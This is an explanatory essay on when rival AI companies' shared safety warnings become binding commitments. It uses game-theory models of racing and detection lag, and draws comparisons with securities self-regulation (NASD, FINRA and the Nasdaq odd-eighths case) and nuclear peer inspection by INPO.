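# When rival AI companies' shared warnings become binding safety commitments, compared with finance, nuclear power and chemicals

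## What turns a shared warning into a binding promise

Industry self-regulation means that firms in an industry set rules for themselves, usually through a joint body. It often starts with a shared warning, in which competitors say publicly that their business is dangerous and that all of them should take more care. This sometimes leads to rules that bind every firm, with inspectors and penalties, as it did for American securities dealers and nuclear plant operators in the twentieth century. In other cases little changes for years, as with Responsible Care, the chemical makers' safety code, which at first had no penalties. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face the choice of whether to adopt binding rules. In July 2026, more than 1,200 of their employees signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Fortune,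 2026).

Sincere fear of a danger does not by itself produce restraint. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would back a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," Hassabis answered. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), begins with this exchange. Both rivals want a slowdown, but neither slows down, because a firm that holds back immediately loses time and customers, while the added safety benefits everyone and may disappear if a rival presses on.

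### Cheap talk, binding commitments and five tests

A statement is cheap talk if a firm loses nothing by making or breaking it. A commitment is binding if others are likely to notice a breach and the firm would lose more from the breach than it gained. A signed document can therefore be cheap talk if nobody checks compliance, and an unsigned understanding can be binding if rivals watch each other closely and retaliate. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which concerns states rather than firms, makes a related distinction between a commitment, which is any pledge about future conduct, and a credible commitment, which adversaries believe. It describes how states can earn that belief through costly signals or by taking steps that make the forbidden act difficult or impossible. A credible commitment in this sense may still not be binding, because a rival may trust a promise that nothing enforces.

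Firms have a selfish reason to want each other bound. The public often cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one, so one firm's accident harms the reputation of all of them. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) treats this shared reputation as a commons, like a fishery, that every firm draws on whether or not it helps to maintain it. That encourages free riding, where a firm benefits from other firms' restraint without showing the same restraint itself.

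Firms that join a scheme can also weaken it. Under adverse selection, the worst performers join to look like the best. Under moral hazard, members make less effort once membership protects their reputation. Lenox expects both wherever a scheme neither checks its members nor punishes them, and cites a comparison of four trade-association programmes covering more than 4,000 US firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members who broke the rules, and the less successful ones did not. Lenox conjectures that expulsion made the difference, but four programmes are thin evidence.

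The threat of expulsion is limited because a firm can resign first. Many schemes therefore depend on an outside power, such as a regulator, court or insurer, to act when the industry body's own pressure fails.

Five tests help to tell a binding commitment from cheap talk:

1. Coverage: are all the relevant rivals in? A firm outside profits from the insiders' restraint and gives them a reason to quit.
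2. Precision: can an outsider recognise a breach? A promise to act responsibly rules out nothing in particular.
3. Verification: does someone other than the firm check, and how soon would that person find a breach?
4. Penalty: does a breach cost the firm more than it gains?
5. Cost of leaving: what does a firm lose by resigning? If the answer is nothing, the penalty is optional.

Many voluntary schemes have lacked precision and verification. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) summarises a review of 61 environmental agreements, most of them American. Two thirds did not require participants to set targets and show that they had met them, and almost half had no monitoring requirement.

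### Why the speed of detection matters

A repeated prisoner's dilemma with invented numbers shows how these tests work together. In each period, two competing firms choose whether to restrain themselves or race. If both restrain themselves, each earns 3. If only one races, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. If both race, each earns 1. In a single period, a firm earns more by racing whatever its rival does: 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both firms therefore race and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had held back.

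The calculation changes when firms face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each firm restrains itself until it sees a breach, then races in every later period. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of profit in the next period, so a patient firm has a δ close to 1. Keeping the deal is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which sums to 3/(1 − δ). Breaking it brings 5 once and then 1 in every later period, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the deal is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which means δ ≥ 0.5.

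If a breach stays hidden for k periods, the cheat collects 5 in each period before the rival reacts, and the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 0.5, or δ ≥ 0.5^(1/k). For k = 4, the threshold is about 0.84. A larger payoff from cheating raises the threshold further, as the right-hand column shows for a cheat who earns 9.

| Periods before the rival notices | Lowest δ that sustains restraint, cheat earns 5 | Lowest δ, cheat earns 9 |
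|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

An inspector who cuts the delay from four periods to one therefore lets the deal hold among much less patient firms, even if the punishment stays the same. The discount factor, δ, also reflects the chance that the game continues. If a firm sees a 10 per cent chance each period that the race will end for good, its δ cannot exceed 0.9. With a four-period delay, a δ of 0.9 is enough to sustain the deal if the cheat earns 5, but not if the cheat earns 9. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue more generally in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that repeated dealings help AI companies cooperate, because each wants to build trust early and avoid retaliation, but that very rapid progress would make the race more like a game played once.

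The example makes restraint look easier than it is in some respects. Patience makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If each firm expects the other to race from the start, racing is the best reply at every value of δ. Retaliation also hurts the firm that retaliates, whose payoff drops from 3 to 1 along with the cheat's. The firms must also agree on what counts as a breach. Askell and colleagues warn that an unclear agreement may leave rivals no bright line to respond to, so precision needs a separate test.

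A richer model leads to a similar conclusion about delay. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower rate. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, a disaster can occur that permanently ends both firms' profits. Each firm sees the other's progress only after a lag, because companies build AI models internally before releasing them.

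Whether an agreement to keep pace with safety can survive depends on the hazard of racing and, in some cases, on the lag before a company detects that its rival is cheating. Let g be the speed at which safety advances as a fraction of full speed, α the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's capability lowers it. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), no such agreement survives, however good the monitoring. If it is above (1 − g)α, an agreement can survive any lag. Between those values, and provided the hazard never rises above the upper one, an agreement survives only if the lag is short enough. A company that races in secret gains a lead equal to the lag times (1 − g). If safety advances at half of full speed, six months of secrecy give it a lead of three months' full-speed work, which its rival cannot undo by retaliating. Fudenberg and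 Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag. But joint racing remains a possible outcome at every lag and every level of hazard, so inspection can make an agreement workable without bringing it about.

A shared warning helps in a limited way, because firms need some agreement about the danger before they make a deal. Firms that think the hazard is low will not keep to a deal, even under perfect inspection.

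The threat of retaliation over many periods does not deter a firm that expects one breach to settle the contest. To deter such a firm, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed the gain from the breach. A breach worth $2 billion with a one-in-four chance of detection calls for a penalty above $8 billion. If the chance of detection rises to 80 per cent, the penalty need only exceed $2.5 billion. Few voluntary bodies can impose sums like these. Lenox notes that fines among competitors raise antitrust concerns and that a member can avoid punishment by leaving. A voluntary body can therefore take no more from a member than membership is worth. If membership is worth $1 billion, the firm will still commit the $2 billion breach even when detection is certain.

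### How far the threat of regulation goes

Firms often restrain themselves to keep the government from regulating them. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) models how many firms will take part when a regulator sets a pollution target for a whole industry and threatens every firm with a tax if the industry misses it. Joining is voluntary, and the firms that join share the work equally. In an example with two firms, each earns 64 under the tax and 96 if both cut their pollution. If one firm makes all the cuts, it earns 84 and the other earns 100. Shared effort does not last, because either firm can raise its earnings from 96 to 100 by stopping. The remaining firm then keeps cutting, because stopping would trigger the tax and lower its earnings from 84 to 64.

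The same logic applies to six firms. Suppose regulation would cost each firm 10, and preventing it costs 28 in total. Two firms will not do it, since each would pay 14. Three will, at about 9.3 each. None of the three can gain by leaving, because the remaining two would give up and the leaver would then pay 10. A group of four, at 7 each, is not stable, because any one member can leave, pay nothing, and count on the other three to carry on. So three firms pay and the other three benefit without paying. Dawson and Segerson prove that, in general, the only voluntary group that both meets the target and holds together is the smallest one its members find worthwhile. They also show that the effort may never start. In the six-firm case, no firm would act alone at a cost of 28, so if each expects the others to do nothing, none will act.

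The less likely the firms think regulation is, the more of them must join. If they put the chance at one half, the expected cost to each falls to 5. Five firms sharing the cost of the scheme would pay 5.6 each, so all six must join, at about 4.7 each, and a single refusal ends the scheme. Below a chance of about 47 per cent, the whole industry expects to lose less than 28, and no group will pay. Enforcement also adds to the cost. McEvoy and Stranlund (2007), in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, object that earlier theory overlooked the fact that even voluntary agreements need enforcing. If inspectors add 3 to the cost of 28, three firms would have to pay 10.3 each, more than the 10 each would lose if regulation were certain, so the scheme needs a fourth.

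This result is hard to carry over to AI because catastrophic risk may not add up across firms as pollution does. Three chemical firms can cut their pollution further to make up for three that do nothing, because only the total matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, the hazard depends on whichever firm is furthest ahead, so restraint by the others does nothing to offset one firm that races. Leaving some firms out of a pollution agreement may therefore be unfair but tolerable, while leaving some out of an agreement about dangerous capabilities may defeat its purpose.

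### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance problem

The discussion so far has assumed that each firm wants to race while its rival holds back. Commentators often see the AI race this way; Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls it "the classic prisoner's dilemma". Hassabis and Amodei, however, described a firm that would rather slow down with its rivals than race ahead of them.

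If the added danger cuts the payoff for racing alone in the earlier example from 5 to 2, restraint becomes the better reply to restraint (3 against 2), while racing remains the better reply to racing (1 against 0). This is an assurance problem, in which each firm would hold back if it were sure the others would too. It has two stable outcomes, one where all firms hold back and one where they all race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this structure a trust dilemma and argues that it fits a race between states to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does.

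Using the method of Askell and colleagues, we can calculate how confident a firm must be that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, a firm that holds back gets 3 if its rival does too and 0 if not, for an average of 3p. A firm that races gets 2 if its rival holds back and 1 if not, for an average of 2p + (1 − p). The firm therefore holds back if p is above one half. If holding back alone would ruin the firm, so that the payoff is −4 instead of 0, p must exceed 0.83. Two companies with the same fears can therefore behave differently because one has less cash or a closer competitor.

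The remedy depends on which game the firms are in. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a firm cheats even when it is certain its rival will hold back, so only a penalty will restrain it. In an assurance problem, a firm that is certain of its rival's restraint will hold back too, so good inspection might be enough without a penalty. Even then, a promise alone is weak evidence of restraint. A firm that secretly plans to race earns 2 if its rival holds back and 1 if it doesn't, so it also has reason to promise restraint.

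In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that which of the two problems firms face depends on the level of danger. When the risk is low relative to the profit from advancing, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, they do not race past the point where a firm would stop if its rival had stopped. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, a race that is certain to end in disaster can sustain itself.

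Doubt about the rival does similar damage. When each firm thinks the other is likely to be a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium of the model ends in disaster. At moderate levels of trust, the firms may either stop immediately or race to disaster. Faster detection can backfire here, because a firm then loses little by waiting until it has seen the other stop, and if both wait, neither stops. Early stopping holds again only when detection becomes faster still. The model therefore implies that an inspection system with moderately fast detection could be worse than a slow one.

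A small loss from slowing down first can keep two firms racing, even when both would do better by slowing together. For one set of values in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the payoff formulas give two tied firms 0.40 each if both keep pace with safety and about 0.345 each if they race, a loss of 14 per cent. A firm slightly ahead that slows for a while against a rival that never slows gets 0.340, about 1.5 per cent less than it would get by racing at once.

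### A model of voluntary pledges in an AI race

These models leave out the step at which a firm may sign or refuse a pledge. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) add that step in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Two developers race for a large prize over about 100 rounds. In each round, safe work costs something and moves a developer forward one step, while unsafe work costs nothing and moves it further, 1.5 steps in the main example. A developer who wins by unsafe work may suffer a disaster and lose everything. The model tracks which habits spread in a population of 100 such developers, where the less successful tend to copy the more successful.

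Without pledges or punishment, the outcome in the model depends on the probability of disaster. With the 1.5-step speed, unsafe work spreads when that probability is below one third, which is also the better result for the group under the model's assumptions. Above about 78 per cent, safe work spreads and is better for the group. Between these values, unsafe work takes over even though safe work would be better for everyone. Punishing all unsafe work helps in this middle range, but it also suppresses risk-taking at the low end, which is useful innovation in the model. A regulator may not know in advance which range a new technology falls in.

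The pledge is meant to work despite that ignorance. Before the race, both developers can promise to work safely, and the promise takes effect only if both make it. A developer who refuses can work unsafely without punishment. One who promises and then cheats is slowed down, either by its partner, which accepts a loss to do so, or by an outside institution. At low risk, developers who openly refuse to pledge prevail. In the lower part of the middle range, those who pledge, keep their word and punish cheats prevail. At higher risk, developers who work safely without any pledge take over. An outside punisher produces much the same pattern. However, some false pledgers survive when punishing sets the punisher back as much as the cheat.

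The pledge works mainly because it is both binding and conditional. It is binding from the start because it carries a penalty, and the results provide no evidence that pledges without one work. It is conditional because each company promises to act only if named rivals verifiably do the same. The successful pledgers race against anyone who declines to sign.

The model's assumptions are generous. It assumes that cheating is always detected, so it omits the delay in detection that caused the problem in the repeated game. Han and colleagues leave pledges among more than two developers to later work, so the model also omits the free riding that appears among six. A company may have no lawful way to slow down a competitor, although they suggest that legal contracts could enforce the pledge. The model also assumes that a disaster harms only the developer who took the risk. Its low-risk range, in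 which unsafe work is good for everyone, therefore ignores harm to the public. If the public bore part of that harm, it would want safe work at lower probabilities of disaster than the model implies.

Developers in the model also settle on a policy and keep to it for the whole race, whereas people react to each other. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 participants played a similar race in pairs, choosing safe or unsafe development in each round. The experimenters set the maximum probability of a setback at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. They expected more caution at 90 than at 60 but found no significant difference. A participant's general appetite for risk did not predict unsafe choices either. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had done so in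 the previous round, and those who had fallen behind took more risks than those in front. The experimenters looked for these last patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and volunteers in a short game are very different from company boards. Still, the participants knew the danger they faced, and its size affected their choices less than their opponent's last move did.

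## Securities dealers from 1938: compulsory membership under state supervision

American securities dealers had a code of conduct long before they could enforce one. In 1912 investment houses founded a national association to raise standards in their trade. It had no power over its members, and many preferred it that way, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*. The crash of 1929 made them more willing to accept rules. Investment banks sold $11.5 billion of securities that year but only about $1 billion a year from 1932 to 1934. McGowan's *The NASD* (1974) treats the fall as a measure of lost public confidence, though the Depression would have reduced sales anyway.

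A New Deal law of 1933 let industries write codes with legal force, and the investment bankers wrote one. The Supreme Court struck the law down in 1935. McGowan reports that about 90 per cent of registered dealers still wanted to keep the code and gave money to support it. But according to a history published by a congressional subcommittee in 1959, enforcement was "impossible" without legislation. The dealers therefore worked with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises the securities markets, to draft a statute.

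The Maloney Act, which Congress passed in June 1938, covered the over-the-counter market, where dealers trade directly with customers and each other instead of on an exchange. In August 1939 the dealers registered the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which had 2,616 member firms by the end of the year. NASD was a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), an industry body that makes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision.

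### How the Maloney Act worked

The U.S. Congress (1938) gave the association power over its members, under the SEC's supervision. To register, an association needed rules that prohibited fraud and set penalties, including fines, suspension and expulsion. A new rule took effect 30 days after the association filed it, unless the SEC objected. The SEC could also cancel existing rules, and on some matters, including discipline and the choice of officers, it could rewrite them if the association refused to change them.

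A member could appeal a penalty to the SEC, and the appeal suspended the penalty until the SEC ruled. If the association failed to enforce its own rules, the SEC could revoke its registration or remove the officers responsible. The SEC could also expel a member directly for breaking securities law. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in 1938, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door.

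Dealers did not have to join, but staying out was expensive. Dealers routinely sell to each other below the public price, and the Act let the association forbid members to give outsiders that discount. A non-member would then pay the retail price for securities it hoped to resell at retail. It also lost the usual concessions on mutual funds and could not join members in distributing new issues. Non-members therefore faced higher costs, whereas outsiders gain from the members' efforts in the pollution agreements that Dawson and Segerson modelled. Competitors who jointly deny discounts to a rival would normally risk an antitrust suit, but the Act overrode any conflicting federal law then in force.

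An early case showed that, without SEC review, NASD could have used its disciplinary powers to run a cartel. In 1939 a group of dealers agreed on a fixed price for selling $30 million of an Indiana utility's bonds. When the bonds sold slowly, many dealers cut the price, and NASD punished them for breaking the agreement. McGowan recounts that the SEC set aside the penalties in the cases it reviewed, because the Act barred NASD from fixing prices.

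By 1962 about 4,750 of the 5,785 registered dealers belonged to NASD. In 1964 Congress put the rest under direct SEC regulation, which suited firms that disliked having competitors police them. The number of firms choosing this option fell from 455 in 1969 to 276 in mid-1973. Congress later made membership compulsory. In 2007 NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which now has more than 3,000 member firms. Thomas (2026) notes in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that every brokerage must join, and proposes a similar body for AI.

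FINRA's members pay for its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's. Minor rule changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes need public comment and SEC approval first, which often takes a few months. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

### Inspections and penalties

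At first, NASD could not afford to visit every member. During the Second World War it relied heavily on questionnaires, which showed whether firms charged fair prices but missed other abuses, such as excessive trading in a customer's account to earn commissions. It later sent examiners on surprise visits, but until 1962 nine of its thirteen districts had no permanent examiner. An SEC study in 1963 concluded that NASD had made progress mainly when the SEC or Congress was about to act. The threat of regulation can push an industry into forming a scheme, and after 25 years this one still needed that threat to keep working.

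By 1973 NASD was examining members' main offices 3,737 times a year, an average of slightly more than once per member firm. The table compares NASD's penalties that year, taken from McGowan, with the 2024 penalties in FINRA's *Key Statistics*.

| Penalty | NASD, 1973 | FINRA, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms expelled | 61 | 4 |
| Firms suspended | 49 | 4 |
| Individuals barred | 183 | 182 |
| Individuals suspended | 69 | 354 |
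| Fines | $0.47 million collected, including costs | $75.6 million ordered, including surrendered profits |

NASD expelled about one member firm in 60 in 1973. FINRA expelled fewer than one in 750 in 2024, although it barred almost as many people as NASD had in 1973. The drop in expulsions may reflect better firms, stricter entry or a more lenient regulator, but the counts alone are not enough to tell which. FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. It ordered 10 fines of $1 million or more that year, down from 15, and the money it ordered firms to repay customers fell by 35 per cent to about $15 million, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*.

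The 2024 fines average about $25,000 across 3,000 firms, a small sum for a large bank. Expulsion is far more serious, because a brokerage cannot lawfully operate outside FINRA. The threat of expulsion may affect small firms most. InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire* (2026) reports that their executives have long complained that FINRA pursues businesses without the resources to fight back. These firms have an interest in lighter enforcement, but NASD's treatment of its largest dealers in the 1990s makes their complaints hard to dismiss.

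### The missing eighths

NASD had founded the Nasdaq stock market in 1971 and both owned and regulated it. Nasdaq's market makers were dealers who stood ready to buy a stock at one posted price, the bid, and sell it at a higher one, the ask. The gap between the best bid and the best ask on the market, called the inside spread, is a cost to investors. A customer who bought 1,000 shares and sold them immediately would lose $250 if the spread was 25 cents, and $125 if it was 12.5 cents.

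Most share prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks. In 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted an odd eighth, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. When dealers quoted only in quarters, the inside spread could not fall below 25 cents. Neither trading activity nor the other usual influences on spreads explained the pattern.

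Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. On 27 May dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began quoting odd eighths much more often, and average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half, according to *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-8th Quotes* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994). The same happened in Apple on the next trading day. In Apple and Microsoft, for which the study had each dealer's quotes, virtually all the dealers changed together.

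The SEC investigated and published its findings in August 1996. Its staff had reviewed thousands of hours of traders' recorded telephone calls and found an unwritten rule. A dealer whose own bid and ask were at least 75 cents apart was expected to move its prices only in quarters. To use eighths, it first had to narrow that gap, which made trading riskier. Before May 1994, more than 80 per cent of domestic stocks on Nasdaq's main list fitted this rule. Traders who broke it might be told "You're spoiling it for everybody," according to the Justice Department (1996). They received harassing calls, and some dealers refused to trade with them.

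Investigators found no evidence that the dealers had met and expressly agreed to avoid odd-eighth quotes. Yet the convention bound them more tightly than many written codes bind their signatories. An odd eighth was easy to recognise and appeared on every dealer's screen at once, and the dealer who quoted it still needed to trade with those rivals. The dealers were in a repeated game in which breaches were detected almost immediately, and under those conditions even fairly impatient firms keep to a deal.

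NASD knew about the convention by 1990. At a meeting of its trading committee that June, one member described the practice as an "ethic", and others said anyone who narrowed spreads would get calls. The committee decided this was a matter for a traders' association. In 1992 an NASD executive wrote a memo recommending protection for dealers who competed on price. Senior management received it but opened no investigation. After the newspaper reports in 1994, NASD issued denials and paid for research to discredit the finding.

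The SEC also compared how NASD treated different members. Market makers had long dominated the committees that decided whether to bring charges. From 1991 to 1994 NASD brought only six formal cases against large firms for refusing to trade at their posted prices. It brought 13 in 1995, after learning that the SEC was concerned. Meanwhile it had set up a telephone line for reports of rule-breaking on its automatic system for small orders. Market makers disliked this system because it forced them to honour their prices. When brokers who used the system filed several thousand complaints against market makers, an NASD committee excluded most of the complaints from possible disciplinary action.

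In the Nasdaq case, NASD favoured the members who controlled its committees, at the expense of investors and of smaller members who competed with them. Membership alone gave a firm little protection, since NASD had expelled dozens of firms in a single year. The case therefore supports a narrower claim than the one critics of self-regulation often make, that an industry body protects its members.

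### The dealers' defence

Some economists thought the dealers had not colluded. Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, pointed to preference trading, in which a broker sends its customers' orders to a chosen dealer who promises to match the best price on the market. A dealer who posts a better price therefore attracts few new orders and earns less on the orders it already receives. Kandel and Marx (1997), in *Nasdaq market structure and spread patterns*, showed with a model that competition among dealers need not push spreads down to cost when prices move in fixed steps. Economists working for the dealers' lawyers called collusion "extraordinarily unlikely", according to Cornerstone Research's *NASDAQ Market Makers Antitrust Litigation*.

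The investors suing the dealers also had a paid consultant, Barclay, whose 1997 paper *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq* examined stocks that moved from Nasdaq to other exchanges. If these stocks had wide spreads because they were costly to trade, the spreads should have stayed wide after the move. Instead, they narrowed immediately for stocks whose dealers had avoided odd eighths, but not for the others. This is evidence against high costs as the explanation, but weaker evidence against preference trading, which may have ended for these stocks when they left Nasdaq.

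The SEC relied partly on evidence from Instinet, a private trading system where dealers' orders were anonymous and did not affect the public spread. The same dealers used odd and even eighths almost equally on Instinet, in stocks they quoted only in quarters on Nasdaq. This shows they would trade at finer prices when the public did not benefit. A defender of the dealers could reply that each had its own reason to keep the public spread wide. The sudden change in May 1994 is also less conclusive because an NASD executive had urged market makers to narrow their spreads at a meeting on 24 May.

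The telephone calls are much harder to explain innocently. Preference trading gives a dealer a reason not to narrow its own quote, but a dealer who harasses a rival for narrowing its quote is trying to stop competition. No court ruled on the question, because the dealers settled the government's case without admitting anything.

### What the government changed

The Justice Department sued 24 firms on 17 July 1996 and settled with them the same day. It could not seek damages or fines in such a case, so it imposed surveillance. The order in *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al* (1996) required each firm to record and listen to its traders' calls for 3.5 per cent of their total hours, up to 70 hours a week, and to send suspicious conversations to the government within ten business days. Officials could arrive unannounced and listen to calls live. A trader who knowingly broke the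 order risked a fine or jail for contempt of court.

Three weeks later the SEC censured NASD, which committed $100 million over five years to better surveillance and more staff. NASD had already given people from outside the industry a majority on its board and moved regulation into a subsidiary separate from the stock market. It now agreed that its member committees would no longer decide whether to bring charges and that professional officers would preside over disciplinary hearings, though industry members kept a majority on each panel. The SEC accepted some responsibility for failing to prevent the abuses.

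The largest penalty came from a class action by investors, which 37 brokerages settled for $1.03 billion in 1998. The SEC did not open proceedings against individual firms and traders until January 1999, more than four years after the newspaper reports (*In the Matter of Certain Market Making Activities on Nasdaq*, 1999). Two academics had exposed the convention and outsiders with legal powers then punished it, although NASD had been warned before any of them.

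The SEC nevertheless kept self-regulation. It argued in 1996 that practitioners understand the business, that their association saves public money, and that it can hold members to higher ethical standards than the law does. These advantages depend on the association investigating its own leading members, which NASD had failed to do.

### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

The power that makes FINRA's rules binding has been challenged as unconstitutional. Alpine Securities, a brokerage that FINRA was trying to expel through a fast-track procedure, argued that a private body could not exercise such power over it. It relied partly on the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits how far Congress can hand government authority to private organisations. It also argued FINRA's officials were exercising federal power without the appointment the Constitution requires.

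In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had fully reviewed the decision or the time to seek review had expired. The ruling was preliminary, based on findings that Alpine was likely to win on this point and would suffer irreparable harm if expelled before that review (Stradley Ronon, *D.C. Circuit Ruling*). Unlike a person barred from trading, a firm that exists to trade securities cannot find other work during an appeal. The majority did not decide the appointments question (Sidley, *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update*, 2024).

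The 1938 Act originally suspended any penalty while a member appealed to the SEC, and the ruling gave Alpine the same protection. The drawback is that a dishonest firm may keep trading while the SEC considers its case.

In its *Brief in Opposition* (2025), FINRA defended itself as a private corporation in a "centuries-old tradition of securities self-regulation". The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal on 2 June 2025, which left FINRA's structure in place but did not settle whether it is constitutional, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025). On 23 April 2026 a federal district judge, Beryl Howell, found that Alpine and another brokerage, Scottsdale Capital Advisors, had failed to plead most of their claims adequately. They also claimed a right to a jury trial before FINRA could penalise them, but Howell held that they had to take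 that claim directly to an appeals court, as Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reported. FINRA therefore keeps its powers for now, and its power to expel is safest when the SEC makes the final decision before a firm closes.

### The five tests

In the early 1990s, Nasdaq dealers were subject to NASD's rules, which were supposed to protect investors, and to their own pricing convention. The table applies the five tests to both.

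| Test | NASD's rules | The pricing convention |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Nearly all dealers | Most Nasdaq dealers |
| Precision | A broad duty of fair dealing, backed by specific rules | Very high: no odd eighths where a dealer's spread was 75 cents or more |
| Verification | Examiners, but weak checks on market makers | Every rival could see a breach on screen |
| Penalty | Fines to expulsion, rarely used against large market makers | Harassing calls and refusals to trade |
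| Cost of leaving | Loss of the right to do business | Repeated trouble with the rivals a dealer traded with |

On paper NASD passed all five tests, and its formal penalties were far heavier than the angry telephone calls that enforced the dealers' convention. The convention still worked better than NASD's rules because the dealers who noticed a breach wanted to punish it. Enforcing NASD's rules on honest quotes and prompt reporting depended on committees in which market makers decided whether to charge other market makers. SEC staff calculated that dealers reported at least 3.6 per cent of Nasdaq trades late between February and December 1994, about 40 times the rate on the New York Stock Exchange, and NASD already had the data that showed this.

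## Nuclear operators from 1979: peer inspection backed by a regulator and an insurer

Unlike the securities dealers, who needed a statute before they could discipline one another, American nuclear utilities set up their own inspectors without one. In March 1979 part of the reactor core melted in Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, a power plant in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident called for strict federal standards, but it also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". In December, two months after the commission reported, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it since.

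Before the accident, the utilities had little to do with each other. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote the best-known study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), learned from officials that each utility had behaved like an "independent barony". The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011) quotes this description in *Changing Business as Usual*, and also Rees's view that the industry united against "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities".

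The threat was real because voters and politicians judged nuclear power as a whole. A utility with a faultless record could lose its plants because of another company's mistake, and it had no way to see inside that company's plants. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, for example, later spurred Germany to give up nuclear power (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). The utilities also had a direct financial tie. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on liability for nuclear accidents, had in effect made them each other's insurers, and that they realized this only after Three Mile Island.

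### How INPO inspects and grades a plant

INPO's board consists mainly of utility chief executives. Its members fund it according to how many reactors they own, and its budget was about $99 million in 2010. An inspection team has about 20 people: roughly a third are permanent INPO staff, another third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are employees of other utilities who join for that one inspection. INPO matches the industry's salaries, so it can hire people who know as much as the operators they inspect.

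In 2010 INPO was inspecting each of the 66 American sites every two years. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, a team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and a week or two on its report. The team watched operators handle emergencies in a simulator and looked at how managers dealt with problems. INPO avoids checklists because it thinks they encourage people to tick boxes. The utility has to answer each criticism with a plan, and the next team checks whether the plan worked.

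Each plant also receives a single grade. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) traces the practice to 1983, when INPO gave chief executives a set of indicators for every station. The grades run from 1, for an excellent plant, to 5, for one whose margin of safety is substantially reduced. By 2010 they were central to an annual meeting each November, where INPO's president privately told the 26 utility chief executives the grade of every site. Any chief executive with a plant graded 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, which had a wider audience, INPO named only the plants with a 1. About 40 per cent of sites had that grade, 40 to 50 per cent had a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent had a 3 or a 4.

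A low grade also costs a utility money, which matters because its chief executive may be able to live with the embarrassment. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer for the industry, covers damage to plants, decontamination and interruptions to power. It can read INPO's ratings at INPO's office, and it charges lower premiums for highly rated plants. It also requires each utility to belong to INPO or show that it has equivalent oversight. No utility has ever tried to show equivalent oversight. If one left INPO, NEIL's board would quickly discuss cancelling that utility's cover.

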